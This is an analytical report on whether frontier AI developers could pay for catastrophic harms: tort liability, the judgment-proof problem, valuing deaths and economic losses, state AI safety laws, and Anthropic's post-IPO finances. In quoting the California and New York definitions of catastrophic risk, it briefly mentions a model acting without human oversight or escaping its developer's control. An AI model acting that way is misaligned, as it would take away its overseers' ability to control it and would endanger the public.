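# The gap between the damage an AI catastrophe could do and what AI developers could pay

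## Why a firm's ability to pay limits what liability can do

A person or company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it could owe. If a court orders a company with $10bn in assets to pay $100bn, its victims will collect at most $10bn. Economists and lawyers first studied this problem in the context of drivers, chemical plants and nuclear power stations. It now also arises with the developers of frontier AI, the handful of companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model that helped someone release a pandemic virus or shut down a power grid could do more damage than its developer could pay for, and a developer in that position has less reason to prevent the damage.

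### What liability does to a firm's calculations

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people sue whoever has wronged them outside a contract, such as a careless driver, a negligent surgeon or the maker of a defective product. It compensates victims, but economists tend to be more interested in how the prospect of a lawsuit changes behavior beforehand. Weil, a law professor, gave the standard account in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview with Filan. Suppose OpenAI sells a product, a customer uses it, and a third person gets hurt. Neither OpenAI nor the customer had to count that risk, so the price leaves it out; economists call such a cost an externality. If the law makes the developer pay for the harm, the risk becomes one of the developer's own costs. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, pointed out that the expectation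 of liability, rather than any actual award, shapes a company's decisions.

In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing a loss (L) of $100bn. The expected harm, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, is $1bn. Extra testing would cost $200m and halve the chance of disaster, so it is worth doing because it removes $500m of expected harm. Such testing is an example of a precaution, which is anything costly that a developer does to make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. A developer that would have to pay for the whole loss would choose to test out of financial self-interest, without a regulator having to work out what the testing should consist of. For Weil, this is the great attraction of liability in a field where nobody yet knows how to make the product safe.

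Now suppose the developer is worth $10bn. If the disaster happens, it loses $10bn and closes, so its expected cost is 1% of $10bn, or $100m. Testing would reduce that to $50m. The firm won't spend $200m on testing to save $50m, even though the danger to everyone else is the same as before.

Two legal rules limit what a firm can be made to pay to what it has. Under limited liability, a corporation's shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but its creditors cannot ordinarily go after their houses or other investments. (Courts sometimes make an exception, called piercing the corporate veil, and hold a shareholder such as a parent company responsible.) Under bankruptcy law, a court divides whatever a failed company has among the people it owes, and once that money runs out, there is nobody left to sue for the rest. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that someone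 with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 just as they would treat one that makes them liable for $30,000. As a result, he argued, people take up dangerous activities they would avoid if they had to bear the full risk, and they are less careful than they should be. Shavell (2005) noted that a party whose assets cover the worst harm it could do will decide correctly both whether to take up an activity and how much care to take.

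Once damages exceed what a firm can pay, liability gives it no further financial reason to prevent a larger disaster. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines a developer with less than $1tn in assets and two ways to release a model. One carries a 1% risk of $1tn in property damage; the other is more profitable and carries a 1% risk of $5tn. If the developer must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, it has no financial reason to prefer the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, similarly observes that if an AI system kills a million people, additional deaths cost the company nothing once the damages have bankrupted it and used up its insurance.

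### What a firm can pay and what its owners can lose

Calling a developer "worth $10bn" could refer to either of two quantities, which an estimate has to distinguish. The payable amount (A) is the most that victims could collect from a developer and its insurers after a catastrophe. The owners' stake (S) is what the developer's owners stand to lose if the firm fails, including the value of future profits that victims could not collect.

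Suppose investors value a developer at $10bn. It has no debts, $3bn in cash and equipment, and an insurance policy that would pay out $1bn. The other $7bn of its value is investors' guess at future profits, which depend on engineers who can resign and customers who may not return after a disaster. If that $7bn disappeared, victims could collect $4bn, while the owners would lose the full $10bn. A small company with a large policy can be in the opposite position. A start-up valued at $500m with $2bn of cover can pay victims more than its owners have at risk, because the insurer pays the $2bn.

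The unpaid share is the part of expected harm that exceeds the payable amount, as a fraction of all expected harm. With several possible losses $L_i$, each with probability $p_i$, and treating them as alternatives of which at most one occurs, it is

$$\text{unpaid share} = \frac{\sum_i p_i \max(L_i - A,\ 0)}{\sum_i p_i L_i}$$

If the only possible loss is $100bn and the firm can pay $10bn, it faces at most a tenth of the loss, and the unpaid share is 90%. Suppose that loss has a 1% chance of happening, and add a 10% chance of a smaller accident costing $5bn. Expected harm rises from $1bn to $1.5bn. The firm can pay for the smaller accident in full ($500m of expected harm) and for a tenth of the larger one ($100m), which leaves $900m unpaid. The unpaid share falls to 60%, although the firm's finances are the same. The share therefore depends on how likely the enormous losses are relative to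 the ordinary ones, and people who agree about a developer's finances can still disagree widely about it. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) starts from the premise that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. This implies that the unpaid share is large, but whether it is depends on those relative probabilities.

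### Two gaps that can move in opposite directions

A shortfall of money after a disaster causes two separate problems, which *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) calls undercompensation and underdeterrence. The compensation gap is the harm for which victims receive nothing from the developer or its insurers. The incentive gap is the harm that the developer doesn't count among its own costs, regardless of who compensates the victims.

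The two gaps are different, even though both are $90bn for the firm worth $10bn in the simplest case. If the government pays the victims the missing $90bn after the disaster, they are compensated as fully as money allows, and taxpayers bear that cost instead. But the incentive gap is still $90bn, because the developer had only $10bn to lose when it was deciding about the extra testing.

Compulsory liability insurance can also close the compensation gap while weakening the incentive to take care, without any government money. Shavell describes an electric utility with a net worth of $200m whose nuclear plant could do $1bn of harm. Without insurance, $800m of that harm would go uncompensated, but the utility would have some reason to train its operators well because its own $200m is at risk. If the law requires it to carry a $1bn liability policy, victims can collect in full. But if the insurer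 cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the premium will not depend on training, and the utility may train them worse than it would without insurance. The premium does make the utility think harder about whether to build the plant. The threat of prison, by contrast, may make managers careful even when their company's assets are tiny compared with the harm, but it does not compensate victims.

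Arguments about AI policy sometimes depend on whether people are more concerned that victims would go uncompensated or that developers would have too little incentive to reduce risk. Some writers have suggested modeling AI liability on the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 American law that limits what nuclear operators can owe after an accident and requires them to insure up to that limit. Weil objects that such a scheme makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate people, and he wants it to reduce the risk.

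The two gaps are also measured differently. The compensation gap is the harm minus what victims could collect, while the incentive gap is the harm minus what the owners stand to lose. For the developer with $4bn that victims could reach and $10bn of its owners' money at stake, a $100bn disaster leaves a compensation gap of $96bn and an incentive gap of $90bn. The difference matters more for smaller losses. An $8bn loss would leave victims $4bn short, but there would be no incentive gap, because the owners stand to lose more than the harm itself.

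### Where the idea came from

John Summers's *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), a comment in a law review, analysed how a limit on what injurers can pay weakens their incentive to take care. Shavell had written a first version of his own paper before Summers's appeared, and he cites Summers's for the narrower point that the problem is milder where the law excuses injurers who took proper care than where it makes them pay regardless. He describes Summers's model as one in which injurers are indifferent to risk and nobody sells liability insurance. The version of Shavell's paper published in 1986 added insurance and separated the decision to take up a dangerous activity from the decision about how much care to take. It also settled the meaning of "judgment-proof". Some lawyers had kept the term for people with no assets, but Shavell applied it to anyone who cannot pay all they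 owe, which can include even a very rich company. For a while scholars used Summers's "disappearing" defendant and Shavell's judgment-proof one as synonyms. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, proposed to distinguish injurers who escape detection from injurers who lack the money to pay, which is the main doubt about a large AI developer.

Weil applied the problem to AI in a January 2024 paper, which proposed punitive damages for near misses as a way around it. Cristian Trout examined it from the perspective of insurance the same year. Friedman proposes making the rest of the industry pay what a failed developer cannot. To show how large the harm could be, he cites the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16tn, and Hurricane Katrina, which cost $125bn. He concludes that no AI firm is likely to be able to cover catastrophic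 damages this large alone. But the first figure is 128 times the second, and a company as large as Google's parent, Alphabet, might well survive a bill for $125bn, so whether a given developer is judgment-proof depends a great deal on the catastrophe.

### Assuming that the developer is liable

A developer's ability to pay matters only if a court would hold it liable. It is simplest for an estimate to assume that a court would, but in practice it might not. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) explain in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for the research organisation RAND, that developers already owe others a general duty of reasonable care, so victims would usually try to prove negligence, and that courts in different states may disagree about whether a developer is liable when a criminal misuses its model. The victim typically also has to show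 that the precaution the developer neglected would have prevented the injury.

The assumption makes the estimate of compensation generous, since victims with only an even chance of winning their case can expect half the amount shown. Its effect on incentives is less obvious. Under strict liability a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, whereas under negligence a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. That can make negligence the better rule for a firm near insolvency, as Shavell and Ramakrishnan both argue. For the firm worth $10bn with a 1% chance of disaster, testing that halves the risk saves $50m in expected cost under strict liability. Under negligence, the same testing saves the whole $100m if it is certain to satisfy a court. If the testing cost $80m instead of $200m, the firm would pay for it under negligence but not under strict liability. This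 result depends heavily on that certainty, and nobody can yet say with confidence what a jury would accept as reasonable care in building a frontier model.

The assumption also requires a functioning court. Weil's list of harms that no award can compensate includes those so disruptive that the legal system stops working. In that case the developer would pay nothing, however rich it was.

### The steps of an estimate

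To estimate the gap for a real developer, one works through four steps.

1. Size the loss. This means a money value for the deaths, the destroyed property and the lost output in each of several possible catastrophes, and a probability for each.
2. Size each payer. The developer's own resources come first, then those of any parent company that a court could reach, then insurance. Government money needs a separate line, because it can fill the compensation gap without touching the incentive gap.
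3. Compute the unpaid share, and compute it again under other people's probabilities.
4. Convert the shortfall into an effect on precaution, using the owners' stake in place of the payable amount. An unpaid share of 90% does not mean that a developer will spend 90% less on safety. The first few million dollars may remove so much risk that even a firm with little to lose would spend them, and the next hundred million may remove so little that only a firm facing the whole loss would.

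## Putting a money figure on an AI catastrophe

A loss figure for a catastrophe has four main parts: deaths, injuries, damaged property and lost output. An estimate for AI can use the standard methods economists have developed for pricing each of these, mostly for road safety, pollution rules and natural disasters. The harder choices are whether to count everything society loses or only what a court would make a developer pay for, and which past or imagined disaster to use in judging how large an AI catastrophe could be.

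### Pricing deaths and injuries

Regulators put a price on deaths whenever they compare the cost of a safety rule with the lives it would save. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the value of a small reduction in many people's risk of death, expressed per death avoided. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains it with an imaginary survey. Researchers ask 100,000 people what they would each pay to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000, which would mean one fewer death in the group on average. If the average answer is $100, the group would pay $10m to avoid one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10m. This is not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

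The current American figures are somewhat higher. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US Department of Health and Human Services' (HHS) central estimate for the value of a death in 2026 as $14.1m, with a low estimate of $6.6m and a high one of $21.5m. HHS takes these values from a review of studies of what people will pay for safety, and adjusts them for inflation and rising incomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, uses $14.2m, up from $9.1m in 2012. That is within 1% of HHS's central estimate, but moving from HHS's low estimate to its high one more than triples the value put on a catastrophe's deaths.

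| Deaths | At $6.6m each (low) | At $14.1m each (central) | At $21.5m each (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.66bn | $1.41bn | $2.15bn |
| 10,000 | $66bn | $141bn | $215bn |
| 1,000,000 | $6.6tn | $14.1tn | $21.5tn |

The last row of the table is less reliable than the first. Divided among about 340 million Americans, the central figure is $4 a person for 100 deaths, about $415 for 10,000 deaths and about $41,000 for a million, which is most of a year's income for many people. Economists derived the value of a statistical life from people's willingness to pay for small reductions in risk, and nobody can keep paying in proportion as the risk grows. The last row therefore probably overstates what Americans could pay to avoid a million deaths, although what people can afford is a poor guide to how bad such an event would be. The table also assumes American victims. Economists usually apply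 lower values in poorer countries, where people have less to spend on safety, and a pandemic's total depends heavily on whether the analyst uses them.

The victims' ages can matter too. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, considered the value of a statistical life appropriate for COVID-19 while nobody knew who would die, but pointed out that researchers later had better estimates of the years of life lost. HHS also has a value per year of life, $611,000, which it gets by dividing $14.1m by 23.1, the number of years a 40-year-old can expect to live after discounting future years at 3%. A victim with ten discounted years left would count for $6.1m. Counting years could therefore halve the estimated loss from a virus that killed mainly old people, but it would make little difference for an attack whose victims were about 40 on average.

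The value of a statistical life has recently become politically contested in the United States. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) criticised the EPA for no longer counting the benefits of lives saved when it evaluates air-pollution rules; the agency had previously used about $11.7m per death. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) called the move a break with a consensus that agencies had relied on for decades under both parties. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance, partly because it seemed to inflate the benefits of regulation. But the commission returned to its earlier method, which is in line with other agencies', and HHS and the Department of Transportation both published new values the following month. The EPA's decision concerns which benefits to count in one kind of rule, so it is not a reason to price a death at zero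 when estimating the damage from an AI catastrophe.

For injuries, regulators use fractions of the same value. The agency that regulates American trucks and buses lists them in *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025). A minor injury counts for 0.003 of a statistical life, a moderate one 0.047, a serious one 0.105, a severe one 0.266 and a critical one 0.593. These fractions cover the loss of health, and the agency adds medical bills, lost work and legal costs separately.

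Suppose an attack kills 10,000 people, seriously injures 40,000 and causes 200,000 minor injuries. The deaths come to $141bn. At HHS's central value, the serious injuries add 40,000 × 0.105 × $14.1m, or $59bn, and the minor ones add $8bn. Counting only the deaths would leave out about a third of the human cost, even with medical bills excluded.

### Adding property damage and lost output

Analysts usually measure property damage by the cost of repairing or replacing what a disaster destroyed. Lost output is the goods and services people would otherwise have produced. An analyst who adds the two can easily count the same harm twice. A factory might be worth $500m because its owner expects it to earn profits for many years. If an explosion destroys it, the loss is $500m for a replacement plus whatever the factory would have earned during the rebuilding. Adding the profits from the rest of its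 life would count the factory a second time.

Lost sales can also overstate the harm to society. If a software failure grounds one airline for a week, some of its passengers will buy tickets from another. The first airline loses that money, but society loses only the trips that people didn't take, the delays and the extra cost of rearranging travel. Adding up the losses companies report after an outage leaves out what their competitors gained.

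The best-known attempt to combine all the parts for a recent catastrophe is the $16tn estimate for COVID-19 that Friedman cites, which the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers made in autumn 2020. According to Harvard Magazine, their total had four parts:

- $7.6tn in lost output;
- $4.4tn for 625,000 premature deaths, at a deliberately cautious $7m each;
- $2.6tn for long-term complications among survivors;
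- $1.6tn for worse mental health.

The sum, $16.2tn, was about 90% of annual US output. In *Appendix to "The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus"*, Cutler and Summers explain that they estimated the first part of it from projections, not measurements. They compared the Congressional Budget Office's projections of the economy up to 2030 from before and after the virus arrived, and added up the difference.

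Those inputs are now out of date. The Institute for Progress cites an official estimate of 1.08 million excess deaths, against the 625,000 that Cutler and Summers had expected. Using the higher death toll and HHS's current value per life, with everything else unchanged, raises the cost of the deaths from $4.4tn to $15.2tn and the total from $16.2tn to $27tn. The new total mixes 2020 and 2025 dollars, so it is only approximate. The economy also recovered faster than the Budget Office had projected in 2020, which would lower the first part of the estimate. The $16tn figure is a forecast from the pandemic's first year, and other reasonable inputs could change it by $10tn.

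Cutler and Summers may have counted some lost output twice, but this makes little difference to their estimate. The amount people will pay to stay alive includes the value to them of the wages they expect to earn and spend, so the statistical value of a worker's life already covers most of the output that worker would have produced. Adding that output again as lost GDP is a common error. An American worker produces roughly $150,000 a year. Even if all 625,000 victims had been workers with ten years left in their jobs, their lost output would have been about $0.9tn, or an eighth of the $7.6tn. Most victims had already retired, and the fall in output came mainly from living people who stayed at home or lost their jobs.

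An engineered virus that killed five million people of working age could be different. The same arithmetic would put their lost output at $7.5tn, as much as Cutler and Summers's entire estimate of economic losses. To avoid counting the victims' output twice, the analyst should include only the output that survivors fail to produce.

### What a court would award

Everything so far measures the social loss, which is the catastrophe's total cost to everyone. A court would usually award less, because tort law limits who can claim and for what.

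The first difference is in how deaths are valued. When someone dies through another's fault, American states let the family or estate sue under wrongful-death and survival statutes. These mainly compensate survivors for lost income and services, and many also cover lost companionship or the victim's suffering before death. Most states award little or nothing for what the victim's life was worth to the victim, which is most of what the value of a statistical life measures. A regulator's analysis may therefore count the death of a retired person without dependants as a $14.1m loss, even though a wrongful-death suit might recover very little.

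The compensation fund that Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 paid families about $2m per death on average, or around $3.5m in today's money, after deducting life insurance and similar payments. Awards ranged from $250,000 to $7.1m and depended largely on what the victim had earned. A jury can award much more in a single case, especially if it adds punitive damages, but an average of a few million dollars per death is a reasonable starting point for a disaster with thousands of victims.

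A second difference, the economic-loss rule, may remove even more from the total. In most American courts, someone who has lost only money, without personal injury or property damage, cannot recover it in an ordinary negligence suit. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles led thousands of people to leave their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income, but the Supreme Court of California ruled against them in 2019. If a cyberattack disabled a power grid, a factory whose machines burned out could sue for the machines and the resulting lost production. A restaurant next door that had to close for a week but suffered no damage probably could not recover its lost income. Some exceptions are set out in statutes, such as the federal law on oil spills, and others are not, but no such statute exists for AI. A developer's own customers can sue on their contracts instead, although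 software contracts usually limit what the supplier owes.

The two measures can give very different figures for the same event. Suppose a cyberattack on a regional grid kills 100 people, seriously injures 1,000, destroys $2bn of equipment and costs businesses $40bn in output. Suppose also that courts award $4m per death, the injured recover the full regulatory value of their injuries, and only $3bn of the lost output belongs to businesses whose own property the attack damaged.

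| Part of the loss | Social loss | Recoverable in court |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths | $1.4bn | $0.4bn |
| 1,000 serious injuries | $1.5bn | $1.5bn |
| Property | $2.0bn | $2.0bn |
| Lost output | $40.0bn | $3.0bn |
| Total | $44.9bn | $6.9bn |

If the developer and its insurers could pay $10bn, they could cover everything a court would order and have $3.1bn left, so the developer would not be judgment-proof. Victims would still go without $38bn because of the law on damages, and compulsory insurance would not get them any more money. Comparing the $10bn with the social loss alone would understate the unpaid amount at $34.9bn, or 78% of the loss, and wrongly attribute it to the developer's lack of money.

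If D stands for the damages a court could award, and D is no more than the loss, the compensation gap for a single catastrophe is

$$\text{compensation gap} = L - \min(D, A)$$

where L is the loss and A the payable amount. The smaller of D and A determines what victims collect. In the grid example D is smaller, so only a change in the law would help them. In a pandemic with a million deaths, awards of $4m each would come to $4tn, and the $10bn developer would pay $10bn whether courts used the wrongful-death figure or the statistical value. Here more generous awards would achieve nothing unless somebody also found more money to pay them. The simpler formula for the unpaid share, which compares L directly with A, therefore works well for the largest catastrophes. For smaller ones an analyst should replace A with D wherever D is lower.

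The incentive gap needs the same correction. The developer will never have to pay the costs that fall on the grid's operators and the closed restaurants, so it has no more financial reason to prevent them than to prevent losses beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. Punitive damages could offset this by raising D, even above L, which is one attraction of Weil's proposal to use them.

### A ladder of reference losses

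Since no AI system has yet caused a disaster of this size, estimates have to borrow figures from elsewhere. Legislators have at least settled where "catastrophic" begins. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

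- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopted the same thresholds. Older accounts, such as TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, give a threshold of 100 people from an earlier draft. In July 2026, Illinois adopted a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as virtually identical. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

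The thresholds for people and for property can represent very different sums. At HHS's central value, 51 deaths come to $719m, which is fairly close to the $1bn threshold for property. But 51 injuries that a road-safety analyst would class as serious come to only about $75m, plus medical bills, so an event can be legally catastrophic while costing less than $100m. Both California and New York also rightly exclude falls in the value of shares. A company's share price falls after a disaster because investors expect lower profits, so counting both that fall and the damage that caused it would count the same loss twice.

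These thresholds determine when a developer has to assess a risk or report an incident. They don't affect what it would owe its victims. The maximum fine in California is $1m per violation. In New York it is $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The New York act gives victims no new right to sue, but it doesn't change their existing rights under other laws. A catastrophe as the statutes define it may leave no gap, because the $10bn developer could pay for $1bn of property damage ten times over.

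The other figures in the ladder come from disasters and scenarios that had nothing to do with frontier AI.

| Reference | Loss | What the figure covers | How anyone arrived at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State thresholds (AGORA; New York State Senate), 2025–26 | More than $1bn, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Property, or people | Legislators chose it |
| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | $5.4bn | Direct losses of the largest 500 US companies, without Microsoft | The insurance-analytics firm Parametrix modeled it |
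| NotPetya, June 2017 | $10bn | Worldwide damage to organisations | The White House made a rough estimate afterwards |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 (Friedman) | $125bn | Mainly property damage, in 2005 dollars | US government scientists estimated it, largely from insurance data |
| Lloyd's cyberattack scenario, 2023 | $3.5tn | World output lost over five years | Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge modeled it |
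| COVID-19 (Cutler and Summers), 2020 | $16.2tn | Output, deaths and illness in the United States alone | The economists combined projections with statistical values |

The two cyber incidents are real events, but both figures are estimates. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. Parametrix's figure, published within days, leaves out small businesses, public bodies and nearly every company outside the United States, so the worldwide loss was certainly larger. Russian military hackers aimed NotPetya, a piece of malicious software, at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world. Large victims such as the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck each reported losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes the $10bn estimate believable but doesn't confirm it. Neither figure includes a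 cost for any deaths or injuries.

The Katrina figure is the best supported of the larger figures, because insurers and public agencies paid for much of the repair. But $125bn in 2005 is roughly $200bn today, and it too leaves out the value of lives lost. Katrina killed around 1,400 people by the US government's revised count, which would add about $20bn at HHS's current value per life. The $125bn is therefore not directly comparable with a recent estimate that includes the value of lives.

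Lloyd's, the London insurance market, imagined a cyberattack on a major financial payments system that disrupted trade across the world. Its $3.5tn damage estimate is an average across versions of the attack ranging from $2.2tn to $16tn. The modelers had to assume how far the disruption would spread and how long it would last, and nobody has seen an event on that scale to check those assumptions against. The figure is the estimated damage if such an attack succeeded, not a prediction that one will. The probability of an attack and the chance that an AI system would be behind it have to be estimated separately.

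The estimates of $3.5tn for a cyberattack and $16.2tn for a pandemic don't show how much worse a pandemic would be, because they count different losses. Lloyd's counted lost output worldwide and put no monetary value on lives. Cutler and Summers counted both output and lives, but only for the United States. The closest comparison uses lost output alone: the pandemic cost the United States $7.6tn over about a decade, while the cyberattack scenario would cost the world $3.5tn over five years.

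Estimates for AI have to scale these figures up or down. Friedman argues that AI could help cause something worse than Katrina or COVID-19, but he does not estimate how much worse. An analyst could produce an estimate by changing one input at a time. For example, if an AI-enabled attack disrupted five times as many organisations as NotPetya did, just as badly and for just as long, the loss would be about $50bn. This assumes that losses grow in proportion to the number of organisations disrupted, but they may well grow faster once companies can no longer turn to unaffected suppliers.

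The estimated loss from an engineered pandemic depends most on the number of deaths, which nobody knows. At $14.1m a death, going from 100,000 American deaths to a million raises the value of the lives lost from $1.4tn to $14.1tn. The economic loss is unlikely to rise tenfold too, because people stay at home and governments close businesses well before the worst happens. These precautions reduce both deaths and output, so a pandemic that kills relatively few people can still be very expensive.

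The largest damage estimates may not need to be precise. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes strict liability, up to a limit, for what he calls critical AI occurrences. He argues that a limit far above about $200bn would probably not make a developer more careful and would only lead it to scale back its activity. This is his judgment about how safety spending responds to very rare disasters, which he does not measure. But the $10bn developer would be bankrupt after either a $200bn loss or a $16tn one, so an error of several trillion dollars in the largest estimates would not change its own calculation. Mistaking a $5bn loss for a $50bn one, however, could change whether it appears judgment-proof.

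### Dividing the loss among those at fault

Several parties would usually have contributed to the catastrophe, so a figure from the ladder shouldn't automatically be charged in full to one developer. Someone has to release the virus, perhaps after a laboratory supplier sold the ingredients without checking the order. A cyberattack succeeds partly because its victims failed to update their software. California's definition covers a model that "materially contributes" to the harm, which requires much less than causing it alone. New York's act expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that someone else is responsible.

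How much this reduces the developer's bill depends on the state. Under several liability, each wrongdoer pays only its share of the damages, in proportion to its fault. Under joint and several liability, victims can collect everything from whichever wrongdoer has money, and that wrongdoer must then try to recover the others' shares. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as medical bills, and several liability to pain and suffering. Suppose a developer has $10bn, and a court finds damages of $20bn and holds the developer 30% at fault and a terrorist with no money 70% at fault. Under several liability, the developer owes $6bn and can pay it. Under joint and several liability, it owes the full $20bn and goes bankrupt, but the victims collect $10bn instead of $6bn.

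The value of a precaution, however, depends on how much of the loss it would prevent, not on the developer's share of fault. If better testing would have kept the terrorist from getting the model's help, and the attack would have failed without that help, the testing would have prevented the whole loss. But a developer that expects to pay 30% of the damages will count only 30% of that benefit. If the terrorist could have found the same instructions in a library, the model added nothing to the loss, and the testing would have prevented none of it. California and New York similarly exclude risks from information that the public can already get elsewhere in substantially the same form.

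## Working out what a developer could pay from its own resources

Estimating the gap requires a figure for what a developer could pay as well as what it would owe. Cash is the most dependable measure. Net assets, yearly cash flow, new capital and market value can all be much larger, but victims would find them harder to collect. For Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, these measures range from a few billion dollars to $1.63tn, so the choice of measure can determine whether the company looks judgment-proof.

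Anthropic is a good worked example because it recently had to disclose its finances. On 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company publishes before it sells shares to the public, and it amended the filing twice in early November.

### Cash and net assets

Cash here includes short-term investments that a company can quickly sell. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* reported that Anthropic had $131.7bn in cash on 30 June 2026. This confirms the figure of about $131bn in commentary on the filing. The blog thezvi pointed out that Anthropic had raised only $141.1bn in its history, so it had kept most of its investors' money. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported almost the same balance, $131.8bn, for 30 September.

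Anthropic then nearly doubled its September balance by selling shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had received about $91.6bn from the public offering and $26.0bn from a private sale to seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Adding both to the September balance gives $249bn, before subtracting bankers' fees and anything the company has spent since.

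Anthropic raised that money to spend on computing power, so it would hold a different amount if a disaster happened in 2029. An estimate for a future year should use the cash the company is likely to have then, which could be much less than $249bn.

Net assets are what a company owns minus what it owes. They include things victims could eventually collect, such as buildings and chips, but accountants record many of these at the price the company paid, less wear and tear. A bankrupt company selling 100,000 specialized chips in a hurry may get far less than the recorded value. Shares in other companies can also lose their value just when the money is needed to pay victims. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100bn at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal, and a catastrophe that ruined Anthropic would wipe out that part of their wealth.

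A fast-growing start-up's net assets can fall on paper when investors value it more highly. Anthropic had raised billions of dollars through convertible notes, a kind of debt that later turns into shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record the increase as a loss, although no cash had left the company. This produced most of a charge of roughly $94.3bn in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). An analyst should treat such notes as shares if they have converted or are certain to, and as debts otherwise.

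### Yearly cash flow and new capital

A company doesn't have to pay a large bill all at once. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP paid $20bn into a compensation fund in instalments, and by 2018 it estimated its total bill at about $65bn. Its customers had no reason to stop buying petrol, so it could pay out of oil revenue as well as by selling parts of the business, and it survived.

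Cash flow from operations is the money a business brings in during a year after paying its running costs. It shows how fast a company could raise money to pay victims. It is measured before spending on new buildings and equipment, which is large for companies building data centers. Amazon's operations brought in about $140bn in 2025, but it had only about $11bn left after that spending. In an emergency, Amazon could stop building and pay victims instead, though it would grow more slowly. Anthropic has much less to redirect. Its cash flow was $3.9bn in the first half of 2026, according to thezvi's reading of the filing, and it made a $567m operating loss in the third quarter.

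A company that lacks the cash may be able to raise it. Suppose that after a disaster a developer has $10bn in cash and owes victims $50bn. If investors think its future profits are worth $60bn, one of them could put in the missing $40bn in return for two-thirds of the company. If they think those profits are worth only $30bn, nobody will put in $40bn, even for the whole company. A developer can therefore raise new capital only to the extent that its business is still worth something after the disaster, and investors' enthusiasm beforehand is little guide to that.

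Borrowing depends on the same future profits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the day of the listing that he hoped the company would earn an investment-grade credit rating and use debt (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Anthropic also had bank credit lines. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, relaying a report in Fortune, put its combined cash and available credit at $146.6bn on 30 September, which implies about $15bn of unused credit. But banks often reserve the right to refuse further loans once a borrower is in serious trouble, and anyone who did lend to the company would compete with the victims for its assets.

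### Why market value is not a fund

Market value is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. On 3 December they reached $122.18, which put the company's market value at about $1.63tn, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Eight days earlier they had traded at $73.85, which implies a market value of about $985bn for the same number of shares. The increase of about $645bn in just over a week gave Anthropic no extra money to pay anyone.

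Estimates of a company's value on the same day can differ widely depending on which shares are counted. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.1tn counting only existing shares, and $1.5tn when also counting shares that employees and others had a right to receive. The $2tn figure in headlines about its first day of trading was based on the larger count.

Most of a developer's market value comes from the profits investors expect it to make, and a catastrophe that gives victims claims against the developer may also end those profits. A government could order the developer to withdraw its model, for example, and customers could switch to a competitor. In *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) noted that five customers accounted for roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, and that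 many customers could reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

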